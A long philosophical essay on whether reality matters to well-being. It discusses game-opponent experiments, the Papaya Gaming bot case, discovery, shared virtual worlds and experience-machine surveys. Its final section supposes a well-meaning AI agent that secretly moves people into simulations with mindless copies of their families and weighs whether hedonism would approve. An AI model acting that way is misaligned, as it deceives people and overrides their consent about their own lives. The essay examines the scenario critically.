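Cairns, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Who but not where*, ran an experiment much like the comparison between Ivan and the program. They recruited 24 postgraduates in pairs of friends to play WoodPong, a simple tennis game. Each pair played in the same room, in separate cubicles as online opponents, and in separate cubicles while believing they were playing the computer, in an order that varied between pairs. In fact, they always played each other.

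After each match, the players answered a questionnaire about how immersed they had been, scored from 31 to 155. The average was 86.5 when they thought they were playing a computer and 108.8 when they knew they were playing a person online, a very large difference of about one and a half standard deviations. When their opponent was in the same room, the average was 113.2, which was not significantly higher than online.

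Only two players had suspected the trick, but since everyone played in all three conditions, some may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. Cairns and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without the deception, in which 12 students played a racing game. Their average was 99.8 against the game's drivers and 115.4 against each other. But people may also race differently from the game's drivers.

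Poinsot, Gorisse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Social Actors Perceived Agency on Social Presence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, got a different result. They had 128 people compete online to name an animal as its blurred picture grew sharper. Everyone faced an algorithm, but the experimenters told half of them that it was another player. This made no significant overall difference to how absorbed they were or how strongly they felt someone else's presence. Among players who could exchange emoticons with the opponent between rounds, those who thought they faced a computer felt the opponent's presence slightly more strongly (3.59 against 3.27 on a seven-point scale).

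The choice of game may explain the disagreement. In WoodPong, players respond to each other's shots, while two people naming animals hardly affect each other. Each of Poinsot's players also met only one kind of opponent, so they couldn't compare kinds. In *Can Machines Think?*, 20 people played against a computer, two robots and a human. They reported more fun the more humanlike the opponent was, although their own choices and reaction times didn't differ significantly.

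If labeling an opponent as human can make a game more immersive, a hedonist can recommend human opponents, or at least the belief that one has them. The WoodPong players who thought they were facing a computer had a real rival without knowing it, just as Clare has the love of a husband who hides it, and they got less out of the game. To test whether a real rival matters apart from the belief in one, we need players in Beth's position, who wrongly think they have a real rival.

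### Opponents that were only scores

Papaya Gaming gave millions of people such an experience. Its apps let players pay to enter tournaments of solitaire, bingo and similar games for cash prizes. It is undisputed that Papaya used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023, according to a federal judge's opinion in a lawsuit against the company, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, 2025). Over the same years, Papaya told complaining customers more than 200 times that it didn't use bots.

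Tushnet's *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award to competitor* (2026) summarises the judge's later ruling. From 2021 to 2024, Papaya's platform had more than 13 million bots and about 11 million human players. Papaya gave the bots usernames and profiles so that they looked like customers. In July 2026 the court ordered Papaya to pay its competitor Skillz $719 million for false advertising. Papaya has appealed, according to PocketGamer.biz's *US court restricts Papaya Gaming from moving assets outside the country* (2026). In Globes' *Papaya founder fights for the future of his gaming empire*, its founder complains that the court excluded critical evidence.

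These bots were essentially scores that Papaya's algorithms assigned, and unlike a chess program, they didn't play. Some filled empty places so that a tournament could finish quickly. Others, which the company called "tailored" bots, made sure that a player finished in a place Papaya had chosen. Every other entrant in such a tournament was a bot. Papaya used tailored bots in about a quarter of its 2.6 billion tournaments, sometimes to give a win to a player on a losing streak. More than 7.3 million people played in at least one tournament that Papaya had arranged for them to win.

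Those winners faced neither a rival's mind nor any real resistance. They were in Nora's position when her father gave away his queen, except that her father loved her. The players had also paid to enter, so their complaints don't show that people value human opponents for their own sake. Papaya's experts claimed that the bots increased the total prize money humans received. Even if that is true, a woman who won because Papaya had lowered her opponents' scores could take the money and still object that she hadn't beaten anyone.

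A better test would be a free chess site where programs of various strengths played fairly under human names. Its users would face real resistance and lose no money, and would lack only a human opponent. Many would surely be annoyed to find out, but probably less annoyed than if the site had also fixed their results. The law does not settle how large that difference would be. The court refused to ban Papaya's bots because Skillz had sued over false advertising, not over the use of bots itself.

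### Discoveries that are late or false

A discovery doesn't seem to need another mind. A castaway who worked out the cause of the tides would have discovered something even if no one ever heard about it, but she would have to be right. Hurka thinks that people on the experience machine lack a "rational connection to reality". This connection can be knowledge, where someone's beliefs fit the world, or achievement, where someone makes the world fit her goal. The fit can't be just luck in either case. A scientist who sets out to learn something and succeeds has both knowledge and achievement.

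Suppose three mathematicians, working alone, each believe they have found the first proof of an important theorem. The first mathematician is right. The second has a valid proof, but someone else published one a century ago. The third has made a mistake, and the supposed theorem is false. All three worked equally hard and feel equally happy.

Both of the later cases have happened to real scientists. Working alone in India, Srinivasa Ramanujan rediscovered many results that European mathematicians already knew. His work still shows how good a mathematician he was. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus, Blondlot went on reporting the same observations. Blondlot had worked hard too, but the rays he thought he had discovered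 did not exist.

On Hurka's model, the first two mathematicians can both score 17. The third misses the top goal, so she scores 10 if all the smaller results are sound, and less if one of them contains the mistake. Stock's pill would give her 0, because it supplies only the joy. The model therefore fits the idea that a false discovery can have some value when the work behind it was real, and it explains why that value depends on where the mistake is.

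Mathematics makes the experience machine harder to assess. If the machine led someone in the tank through a valid proof and she understood every step, she might come to know the theorem. But as with Nozick's result machine, she would not have discovered it, because the machine determined the steps. A physicist in the tank would be worse off, since the experiments she seemed to carry out would never have happened.

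In his model, Hurka doesn't say what is good about being first, but he thinks an activity is better in itself when it produces something good that wouldn't otherwise exist. The first mathematician to prove a theorem gives it to everyone, while the second adds only to her own knowledge. But if a competitor would have published the same proof a week later, the first mathematician only gave the world the theorem a week earlier. If she still cares greatly about that week, she probably cares about winning a race, which requires a real rival.

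It also matters whom she was ahead of. Most people wouldn't think less of her if beings in another galaxy had proved the theorem a million years ago, but they would if the earlier proof were in her university's library. So being first seems to matter mainly among people who could have learned from each other. Someone who wanted only to understand the theorem would lose nothing by being second.

### Shared virtual worlds

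In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers asks whether the experiences a machine supplies might amount to a real world, a question that Nozick set aside. He argues that virtual things are real digital objects, made of data and processes in a computer. In his view, a virtual sword exists, affects other virtual things, and doesn't depend on anyone imagining it. It needn't be an illusion either, because a user who knows she is in a virtual world needn't mistake it for a metal sword.

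Chalmers accepts that a virtual thing isn't always a real thing of the same kind. A virtual kitten isn't a kitten, because kittens are animals. But people in a virtual café can have a real conversation or play a real game of chess.

He also thinks that a shared virtual world avoids much of what Nozick disliked about the machine. Nothing in the machine depends on what the user decides, but users of a virtual world make real choices that affect one another. Someone who gives up her evening there to help a nervous newcomer has really helped him and is really kind. Nozick's first two reasons for refusing, that people want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, therefore don't apply. His third, an objection to being limited to a man-made world, still does, but Chalmers replies that people already live good lives in artificial surroundings, such as cities.

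Yudkowsky's own objection is also mainly about the other people. In the discussion of *Interpersonal Entanglement*, he wrote that being in a holodeck and knowing that the people around you aren't real must change either your feelings or your values. He feared that the owner of the volcano lair would be the only real person there. That gives him no reason to object if Nora plays Ivan in a virtual café with a computer-generated table and sunset. People have long played chess by post without a shared table.

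Hurka's account implies that it hardly matters whether a game's setting is real. He holds that the goal of a game, such as standing on top of a mountain, is trivial in itself, and that all the value lies in the process of reaching it. A virtual climb that required as much planning and skill as Everest would therefore be worth as much. Many mountaineers would disagree. They could say that a virtual climb leaves out the cold, the thin air and the danger, but equipment might one day reproduce even those. If they still insisted on Everest itself, they would be treating the mountain as more than an obstacle.

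Hurka also admits that his model doesn't account for raw physical strength. A weightlifter with better technique can lose to a stronger one, and Hurka isn't sure why people admire strength in weightlifting but not the physical feats of a pie-eating contest. A machine that pushed back against a lifter's arms could make her effort real even if the weights she saw were virtual. She would have lifted no weights, but she doesn't seem to have missed anything as an athlete.

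The physical basis matters more when the goal isn't trivial. A virtual doctor who cures virtual patients with no experiences has cured nobody, however difficult the task was. Hurka discusses Parfit's example of someone who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If the real buildings sank, he would have failed, even if a perfect virtual copy kept the city's appearance. He wants the stones that people laid centuries ago to survive, and the copy has a different history.

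### If we have always lived in a simulation

The hybrid view may seem to make a good life depend on a fact that nobody can check. Suppose that everything people have ever seen or touched is part of a computer simulation. If full value requires real objects, it might seem that nobody has ever made a real discovery or even had a real garden. A mental-state theorist can say that our lives would be exactly as good as we thought.

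Chalmers gives hybrid theorists a way to say nearly the same thing. If people have always lived in a simulation, they learned the word "tree" from the digital things around them, so it refers to those things. Most of their beliefs about trees are true. They are wrong only about what trees ultimately consist of, much as people were before they knew about quantum fields. A botanist in the simulation really discovers how trees grow there. A physicist who thinks she has found the most basic laws of nature has made a bigger mistake, but her laws still describe the world she lives in.

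This doesn't help Q, the woman in Crisp's example whose machine replays someone else's life to her. In a simulation that responds to its inhabitants, someone who opened a different door would find a different room. A replay contains no other rooms, and nothing Q decides changes what happens next.

Some simulations would be worse for their inhabitants than others. If the makers had started a simulation last week and given everyone false memories, a couple who remembered forty years of marriage would have had only a few days of it. If the makers had written every event in advance and forced it to happen, nobody's efforts would have achieved anything. The worst simulation for a woman would be one where everyone else felt nothing, because her husband would then be like Leo. Chalmers thinks that a good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. If he is wrong, she could be sure from her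 own consciousness that she wasn't merely such a simulation, but she couldn't be sure about her husband.

His argument about words has an odd consequence for someone who moved into the simulation at forty. She would have learned the word "tree" outside it, so for her the trees in her new garden would be imitations, while her neighbour, who was born there, would be right to call them trees. If full value required real trees, the same garden would be worth less to her than to him. It seems better to say that what a garden is made of hardly matters, unless she cares about particular trees she left behind, as the man who wanted to save Venice cared about that particular city.

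The table shows which kinds of reality each thing must have for someone to get its full value on the hybrid view. "True belief" means she must be right about what she values. "Physical basis" means what she values must be physical by the standards of the world she grew up in.

| Case | Another mind | True belief | Real effort | Physical basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beating a chess program** | No | Yes, that it resisted | Her own | No |
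| **Beating a rival** | Yes | Yes, that the rival tried | Both players' | No |
| **Discovering a truth** | No | Yes, the discovery itself | Her own | Only if it is about physical things |
| **Being the first to discover it** | Yes, others who could have known | Yes, that nobody did | Her own | Only if it is about physical things |
| **Climbing Everest** | No | Yes, that she climbed it | Her own | Yes, if she wants that mountain |
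| **Saving Venice** | No | Yes, that it survives | Her own | Yes |
| **A friend's company in a virtual world** | Yes | Yes, that he is her friend | No | No |
| **A lover's love** | Yes | Yes, that he loves her | No | No |
| **The warmth of a hot bath** | No | No | No | No |

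## What experiments show about how much people care for reality

Nozick guessed that people would refuse his machine, and most do. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) said they would stay in reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the case rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years, and some said they had responsibilities to other people.

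A student who expects the machine to break down isn't answering the question, which assumes that it works. But a student who won't leave her younger brother to fend for himself shows that she cares about something outside her own experience, because in the machine she could believe that he was fine. Nozick wanted to know what would be best for *her*, so researchers are right to set her answer aside when they test a theory of well-being. Her answer is still good evidence that people value more than their own experiences, and most of the later experiments try to exclude answers like it.

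### People who are already in the machine

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) asks whether people would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. Your brain was put in an experience machine by mistake, and you can now leave. If you would rather stay, the company will remove your memory of the conversation, according to the vignette quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022).

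De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 students. When students were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to go back to them. When they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% did, and when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the result for people already in the machine, but that figure comes only from the prison version, where staying has an obvious appeal.

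The strangest result is that half the students in the Monaco version chose to stay. Someone who cared only about pleasure would probably leave for Monaco, and so would someone who cared about reality. De Brigard thinks the students who stayed were attached to the life they knew, whether or not it was real. But each group had only 24 people, so the 54% in the first version is compatible with anything from about 35% to 72% in a larger population.

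In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) also blames status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment he cites, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about 10% swapped when they could do so for free. In another, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% preferred the one they already had, and only 6% preferred the one another group had.

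This bias could make even a perfect hedonist refuse Nozick's machine. Suppose a woman cares only about pleasure, and her present life is worth 50 to her while life in the machine would be worth 80. People tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, so plugging in feels to her like gaining 80 and losing 100, and she refuses. If she were already in the machine, leaving would feel like gaining 50 and losing 160, so she would stay. Reversing the starting point, as De Brigard did, is therefore a good way to detect the bias.

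The bias may not explain everything. If the students had only wanted to keep what they had, most of them should have stayed when they knew nothing about life outside, as most students kept their mugs. Instead, about half chose to give up the only life they could remember for an unknown one. Some may have been curious, but wanting a real life is also an obvious explanation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that risk aversion may influence these choices. That is plausible, but the title goes further than the evidence supports, because people can dislike risk and change and still care about reality.

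Weijers's idea of an irrational preference is also open to question. He says it would be irrational to prefer your child's first pair of shoes to something that would give you more joy, or your real family to a simulated one that provides the same or better experiences. But that depends on whether only the experiences matter, which is what hedonists and their opponents disagree about. A father who turns down a delightful replica of his daughter is mistaken only if hedonism is true or if all he cares about in his daughter is how she makes him feel.

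### Losing the people one knows

In 2011, Basil Smith raised a different objection to De Brigard's experiment. The students may have chosen to stay in the machine for their families, since leaving would mean losing everybody they knew. The vignette doesn't make clear whether the people in the program have minds of their own. A student who assumed that her mother was a conscious person in the program too may have chosen to stay because she wanted a real relationship to continue.

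Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much these relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences and improved versions of their favourite people. He told them to assume that the machine always worked perfectly and to ignore the effect on others. Of this group, 42% said they should accept. He then asked 101 other people the same question, but added that all their friends and relatives had decided to enter machines of their own and would never have contact with them again, whatever the participants chose. This time, 68% said they should accept.

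Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The percentages can't show that, because they measure how many people chose each option, not how strongly they preferred it. If everyone slightly preferred reality in the first survey and slightly preferred the machine in the second, the share choosing the machine would jump from 0% to 100% even though nobody's values had changed much.

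The rise could also have either of two causes. People may have wanted reality mainly because their friends and families were there, which fits the hybrid view well. Or they may have expected to be lonely outside the machine, which would have increased its advantage in pleasure. To find out which, Weijers would have to promise the second group equally enjoyable new friends in reality. In any case, contact with particular people seems to matter far more to participants than contact with physical objects, since few of those who accepted can have thought the objects alone were a good reason to stay.

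### Choosing for a stranger

In his earlier study with the students, Weijers had tried to remove the biases one at a time. In Nozick's original scenario, 16% of them wanted to enter the machine. By his later account, that share rose by 16 percentage points when he cleared away irrelevant worries, by another 12 when students chose for a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine. In this last version, about 55% of 77 students chose the machine.

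In the last version, a stranger named Boris has just learned that he has been moving between reality and a machine without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose where to spend the rest of his life. Whichever he chooses, he will forget the choice and believe he is in reality. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine worked perfectly.

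This is a much better test of hedonism than Nozick's because the students weren't giving up their own lives, neither option was simply Boris's status quo, and they had instructions to ignore his dependants and any danger of a breakdown. The effect of splitting Boris's life in half is less certain than the other effects. In an earlier round, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 45 of 93 chose it for one without a divided past, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

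Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. Yet 45% chose reality for Boris, although the machine would be vastly more enjoyable and he would never know. If hedonism is true, they were all wrong about what was best for him. The experiment shows that support for Nozick's view is not near-unanimous, but the biases that Weijers set out to remove don't easily explain why such a large minority chose reality.

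Choosing for someone else may also introduce a new bias. People who would take risks for an ideal in their own lives are often reluctant to impose that ideal on a stranger. A woman might refuse a false marriage for herself but still hesitate to tell Boris, who has mostly been unhappy in reality, that he should go back to it for good.

### A pill, and a room of philosophers

In a 2018 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people accepted an experience machine, while 53% accepted an "experience pill". A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, so the difference suggests that some people refuse the machine because they distrust strange machinery.

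But the pill also leaves people in much closer contact with reality. Someone who takes it feels wonderful but still sees the same world, talks to the same friends and does the same job. She isn't wrong about what is happening, though her joy may not suit it. The result therefore doesn't show that half of these people would accept Greg Stock's pill, which simulates the joy of a discovery that nobody has made. A closer test would offer one pill that made real work more enjoyable and another that gave people false memories of succeeding at it.

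Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at following the rules of a thought experiment. The philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the experience machine and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that Löhr classed as failures to imagine the case properly, such as one philosopher's "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

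Sorting reasons in this way involves some judgment. Weijers counted the complaint that the machine seems "unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick also objected to the machine's artificiality. A respondent who calls the machine unnatural may be uneasy about the electrodes or may share Nozick's objection.

In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kimberly Inglis asked people about a future in which a machine gives every sentient being a constant high, something like heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of the respondents called this a good future that we should want to achieve. This counts against the view that pleasure is all that matters, unless people were picturing boredom or addiction. It gives no evidence about whether people value reality in particular, because someone could reject this future for its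 lack of adventures or conversations, real or simulated.

### When the machine offers nothing extra

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists use results like Weijers's to argue that no intuition against their theory is widespread. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks the hedonists have misread the results. People may believe that reality is good in itself but that enough pleasure is better, in which case they would send Boris to the machine without being hedonists.

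For example, someone who uses the earlier weights for the hybrid view would choose the machine for Boris if she took "vastly more enjoyable" to mean more than five times as enjoyable. She would choose reality if both lives were equally enjoyable.

Rowland therefore rewrote Boris's story so that he would be equally happy in reality and in the machine. His best experiences so far had come equally from both, the two lives would be the same length, and he would again not remember the choice. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

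The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 respondents wrote that the choice made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland also argues that indifferent people would have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

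The last part of this reply is weak. Suppose a hedonist thinks there is a 1% chance that she is wrong and that reality would add 10 to the value of Boris's life. Choosing reality then has an expected benefit of 0.1 and no downside for him, so she should choose it every time. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. But it is hard to believe that many of Rowland's respondents reasoned this way, and their written explanations are better evidence than the boxes they ticked. Most of them apparently think that reality is worth having, but the survey can't show how much they value it, because choosing it required no sacrifice.

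In Weijers's version, choosing reality means giving up some enjoyment, but the scenario doesn't specify how much. Researchers could vary the amount by describing life in the machine as 10% more enjoyable than real life to one group, twice as enjoyable to another and ten times as enjoyable to a third. If few people chose reality even at 10%, that would mean most value it only as a tie-breaker. If many still chose it at ten times, their view would be much closer to that of Yudkowsky, who said he would never take Stock's pill.

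### The same words from a person or a program

Experiments with chatbots can change who people think wrote a message without changing its words. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Rubin and colleagues followed in 2025 with experiments in which they told some people that a human had written an AI's reply and told others the truth. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, set out to repeat the first of Rubin's experiments, partly because relationships with AI can replace relationships with people.

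These results show that people respond to more than the words. "I'm so sorry about your father" is more comforting from someone you believe is sorry. But a hedonist can accept this, since the ratings measure how the reply felt. The label changed the experience, and the hedonist says the better experience was better for the person who had it.

The people who wrongly believed a human had answered them were in the same position as the Martha who doesn't know about Leo. They felt cared for, but no human had written the words that made them feel that way. A hybrid theorist thinks they got less than they believed, but a questionnaire about how supported they felt could not reveal that loss. The experiments on opponents have the same limitation, because players can report only how the game felt.

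If the effects that Yin and her colleagues found are additive, the most comforting message is one that an AI writes but the recipient thinks a human sent. Anyone who thinks only the recipient's feelings matter has a reason to prefer such a message. Someone who finds it disturbing probably cares about something the ratings don't measure.

### What people mean by true love

People use the word "real" when they judge love. In *The Ordinary Concept of True Love*, Earp, Do and Knobe asked whether "true love" means a typical case of love, an especially good one, or one that is in some sense real. Their first experiment described a couple, Mario and Jasmine, in 16 versions that varied their intimacy, passion and commitment. In half of them, Mario told a friend that the relationship sometimes felt like the only real thing in his life. In the others, he said he would have to think about it. The 481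 people in the final sample rated how much the relationship was an example of true love and of typical love.

Mario's remark affected ratings of true love more than any other factor did. It accounted for about 20% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 6% for typical love. The researchers had excluded a third of the original 804 participants for misremembering whether Mario was certain that the relationship was real. That kept people who hadn't read the story from adding noise to the results, but it may also have selected those who paid most attention to the remark.

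The second experiment used three relationships that people were likely to disagree about: a childhood romance, a violent partnership and an affair between a professor and a student. The 285 participants rated each relationship they read about for true love, goodness and realness. Among people who agreed about how good a relationship was, those who rated it 50 points higher for realness on a 100-point scale rated it about 20 points higher for true love.

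The experiments don't use "real" to mean that the love is returned. Mario reports how the relationship feels to him, and Martha could say the same about Leo while believing he was a man. In the second experiment, both lovers always had feelings. To test whether people would refuse to call love "true" when the person loved doesn't exist, researchers would have to describe Martha's devotion to all the participants and then tell half of them that Leo was a program. Participants might well say that her love was true but that she didn't have true love, because the phrase can describe a feeling or a relationship. The experiments don't separate the two.

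### A choice whose result nobody notices

An experiment can separate the theories only if the person who lives with the choice will never detect how it turned out. Otherwise the real thing feels different from the imitation, and a hedonist can use that difference to explain any preference for the real thing. The table compares the experience-machine studies by this standard.

| Study | Will the person know afterwards? | Which life is more pleasant? | Share choosing reality |
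|---|---|---|---|
| **De Brigard: no details of real life** | Only if he leaves the machine | Unclear | 54% |
| **De Brigard: artist in Monaco** | Only if he leaves the machine | Probably the real one | 50% |
| **Weijers: own life, family outside** | Only if she stays out | The machine's | 58% |
| **Weijers: Boris** | No | The machine's, by far | 45% |
| **Rowland: Boris** | No | Neither | 90% |

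Only the two stories about Boris fully meet the standard, but they are imaginary, and the person answering has nothing at stake. The choice between two pills, one that saves a friend and one that makes you believe he survived, would meet it too, but it is a thought experiment that has not been used in a survey.

Running such a test with real consequences is difficult because people remember what they chose. Suppose Rosa has written a letter about a bad year and can pay two dollars to have a person rather than a program read it. If she pays, she can enjoy the thought that someone has read it, and a hedonist will say she paid for that thought. Nozick's machine avoids this problem by making its user forget the choice, which no researcher can do.

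One solution is to let Rosa choose for someone else. Carl has written the letter and said that kind replies make him feel heard. He agrees in advance that a volunteer may or may not read it and that he will never find out. A program writes his reply in either case. If Rosa chooses the volunteer, the volunteer will read Carl's letter and spend ten minutes thinking about him, but won't change the reply. If she doesn't, the volunteer will spend the time on a letter from outside the experiment, and Carl will get a few dollars more. He knows that payments vary, so he can't infer Rosa's choice from the amount. He will feel equally heard either way, but someone will actually have heard him only if Rosa chooses the volunteer.

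The researchers could also tell half the choosers that Carl very much wants a human reader, and tell the other half, who are choosing for a different Carl, that he doesn't mind either way. Rosa's choice would then depend on what she thinks is good for him.

| What Rosa thinks is good for Carl | He wants a human reader | He doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Only his experiences** | The money | The money |
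| **Getting what he wants** | The reader, if he wants that more than the money | The money |
| **An experience together with its real object** | The reader, unless the sum is large | The reader, unless the sum is large |

Reality costs Carl money, so the freebie problem doesn't arise, and varying the sum would show how much of his money Rosa would give up for it. The researchers would need to check that she believed Carl couldn't tell the difference. An egoist could still object that she was using Carl's money to buy herself a pleasant feeling. In another version, the sum could come out of Rosa's own pay, but a determined egoist would say that she had only paid more for the same feeling.

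### From answers to value

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only Rosa's opinion about what is good for Carl, and she could be wrong. If nearly everyone chose the reader, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people care only about experiences. But it wouldn't show that reality is good for people, because Silverstein's account of how people learn to hate deception would explain the choice just as well.

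Smith doubted that surveys about the machine could succeed at all, because nobody filling in a survey is in the state of mind of a person who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. Both points seem right, but Smith's matters a great deal for predicting how many people would actually buy Stock's pill, while the Encyclopedia's is a reason to prefer surveys for getting a considered judgment about Boris.

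Most of these respondents were students or Americans doing paid tasks online. The share who refuse the machine may also fall if virtual worlds become ordinary. In Weijers's 2018 survey, the people most interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, although he warns that he tested many possible factors without correcting for the number of tests. Neither the present majority nor a later fall would settle the dispute between hedonists and Nozick's admirers over whether reality matters.

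People are also inconsistent about the underlying principle. Weijers reports that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event can make your life worse if you never feel its effects. They often contradict that answer when he asks whether an insult behind your back is bad for you if you never feel its effects. Anyone who gives both answers has to give one up, and the number of people who contradict themselves in this way doesn't show which one.

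## Whether other people may be given the substitute

Rosa could decide only whether a volunteer read Carl's letter, and Carl agreed beforehand to let her decide. Yudkowsky raises a more alarming possibility in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. An agent might become powerful enough to move people into holodecks and replace those they love with zombies without anyone noticing. He calls this "an important ethical issue" and says the same about agents that could secretly improve people's futures for them.

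Suppose such an agent means well and moves Ruth to a copy of her house while she sleeps, without asking her. Her husband Tom, her two children and all her friends there are copies that feel nothing, and she will never find out. The copies are slightly more patient than the originals, and Ruth enjoys her life 50% more than she did before.

### The secret swap

Someone who thinks only experiences matter has to say that Ruth is better off. Tom isn't, since he wakes up without her, and an impartial hedonist counts his pleasure as much as hers. But the agent can put Tom and each of the children in separate simulations, each with a mindless copy of Ruth. Then nobody grieves, all four enjoy life more than before, and the hedonist has no objection to the result. The hedonist would even favour keeping the simulations secret, because the truth would only upset them.

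A hedonist can still object to making a practice of this. If word got out, people everywhere would wonder about their own husbands and children. Suppose the swap adds 0.5 to the enjoyment of each of the four, a total gain of 2, while a rumour would reduce the enjoyment of a million people by 0.001 each, a total loss of 1,000. The agent should then leave the family alone unless the chance of a leak is below 0.2%. That requirement would stop most agents, but the objection has nothing to do with Ruth, and a careful enough agent can meet it.

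Most preference theorists would say that the agent has harmed Ruth, because she wants to live with Tom and no longer does. Forrester's version of the theory also implies that she was harmed, since she can't be aware of living with Tom when she isn't. Heathwood's version implies that she has lost nothing, because she still believes she has what she wants.

The agent presumably has desires too. If it wants to improve the family's life more strongly than all four of them want to stay together, a theorist who simply adds up everyone's satisfied desires has to let it go ahead. That seems a good reason to give people's desires about their own lives more weight than other people's desires about those lives.

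On the hybrid view, the swap is a large loss. With the earlier weights (2 for the joy, 1 for its real object and 7 for the two together), Ruth's old life with her family was worth 10. Her new life with the copies is 1.5 times as enjoyable, so it is worth 2 × 1.5 = 3. But if the copies made her life more than five times as enjoyable, it would be worth more than her old one. The hybrid view by itself therefore allows replacing someone's family if the copies add enough enjoyment.

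Yudkowsky has a further reason to object, because he also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts. Reversing the swap helps show how much this reason adds. Suppose Ruth has lived among copies since childhood, and the agent secretly moves her to a house where real people love her. She now has what she always thought she had, so hybrid theorists and most preference theorists will say that her life has improved, even though the agent changed it without asking her. Most people would probably mind this swap much less than the first, which suggests that the first is wrong more because the family is mindless than because the agent interfered.

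### A separate machine for everyone

The agent could do to everybody what it did to Ruth's family. Each person would live alone in a machine, with companions who feel nothing, and would believe those companions were conscious. The alternative is for people to keep interacting with one another. They could do so in a shared virtual world as well as in the physical one, so the choice doesn't depend on whether tables and trees are real.

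An impartial hedonist believes that only experiences matter and that everyone's matter equally, so they should recommend the separate machines whenever these produce more pleasure in total. Many people would accept a somewhat less enjoyable life to have real company, but on this view their preference doesn't count against the machines. Critics treat this conclusion as a refutation of hedonism, but a hedonist can accept it and argue that the preference for company is very weak evidence that company is better.

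An example with ten people and invented numbers shows how the views divide. Each person enjoys life with a strength of 1 when they live together, and would enjoy it with a strength of 1.5 in separate machines. Nine have a desire of strength 8 for real companions. The tenth, Dan, doesn't care whether a partner or friend who acts lovingly feels anything. All ten have a desire of strength 3 for the extra enjoyment. An unsatisfied desire counts against a person by its full strength.

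| How to value the arrangement | Together | In separate machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedonism:** total enjoyment | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |
| **Preference theory:** satisfied minus unsatisfied desires | 9 × (8 − 3) − 3 = 42 | 9 × (3 − 8) + 3 = −42 |
| **Hybrid view:** weights of 2, 1 and 7 | 10 × (2 + 1 + 7) = 100 | 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30 |

The rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row. The hedonist chooses the machines if they are even slightly more enjoyable, while the hybrid theorist chooses them only above the same threshold as in Ruth's case. The preference theorist chooses company because nine of the ten want it, and would choose the machines for ten people like Dan.

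One hedonist reply is that the usual examples against the theory also involve unstated changes in other people's experiences. If your friends secretly hated you, they would have a worse time than friends who liked you, because pretending to like someone doesn't feel like liking them. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure therefore has a reason to prefer real friends. This is a good answer to many of the standard cases, and it explains why the agent had to do something about Tom. It doesn't help with the ten people, because the table already includes what each of them feels.

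Another reply is that the machines may use too much energy. Suppose the world has 100 units of energy, a person living with others uses 10, and a person in a machine uses 25. The world can then support ten people living together, with a total enjoyment of 10, or four people in machines, with a total of 6. A hedonist who wants the highest total should choose real company. But if engineers got a machine's energy use below 15 units, the machines would again give the higher total. The reply therefore doesn't answer the critic's objection that a hedonist has no reason to prefer real company once the machines use little enough energy.

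The hedonist may also suspect that people prefer the first arrangement only because "genuine" and "real" sound better than "isolated" and "machine". But the choice can be described without those words, as one between an arrangement in which everyone you talk to is aware of you and one in which nobody is. Most people would probably still want the first, though none of the surveys described earlier used this wording.

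Setting the enjoyment at 1 in both arrangements removes the reward for choosing the machines, so hedonists should be indifferent. A thought experiment can stipulate that the totals match. Anyone choosing between actual worlds faces a real difficulty, because nobody knows how to measure pleasure well enough to be sure that two worlds contain the same amount unless they are identical.

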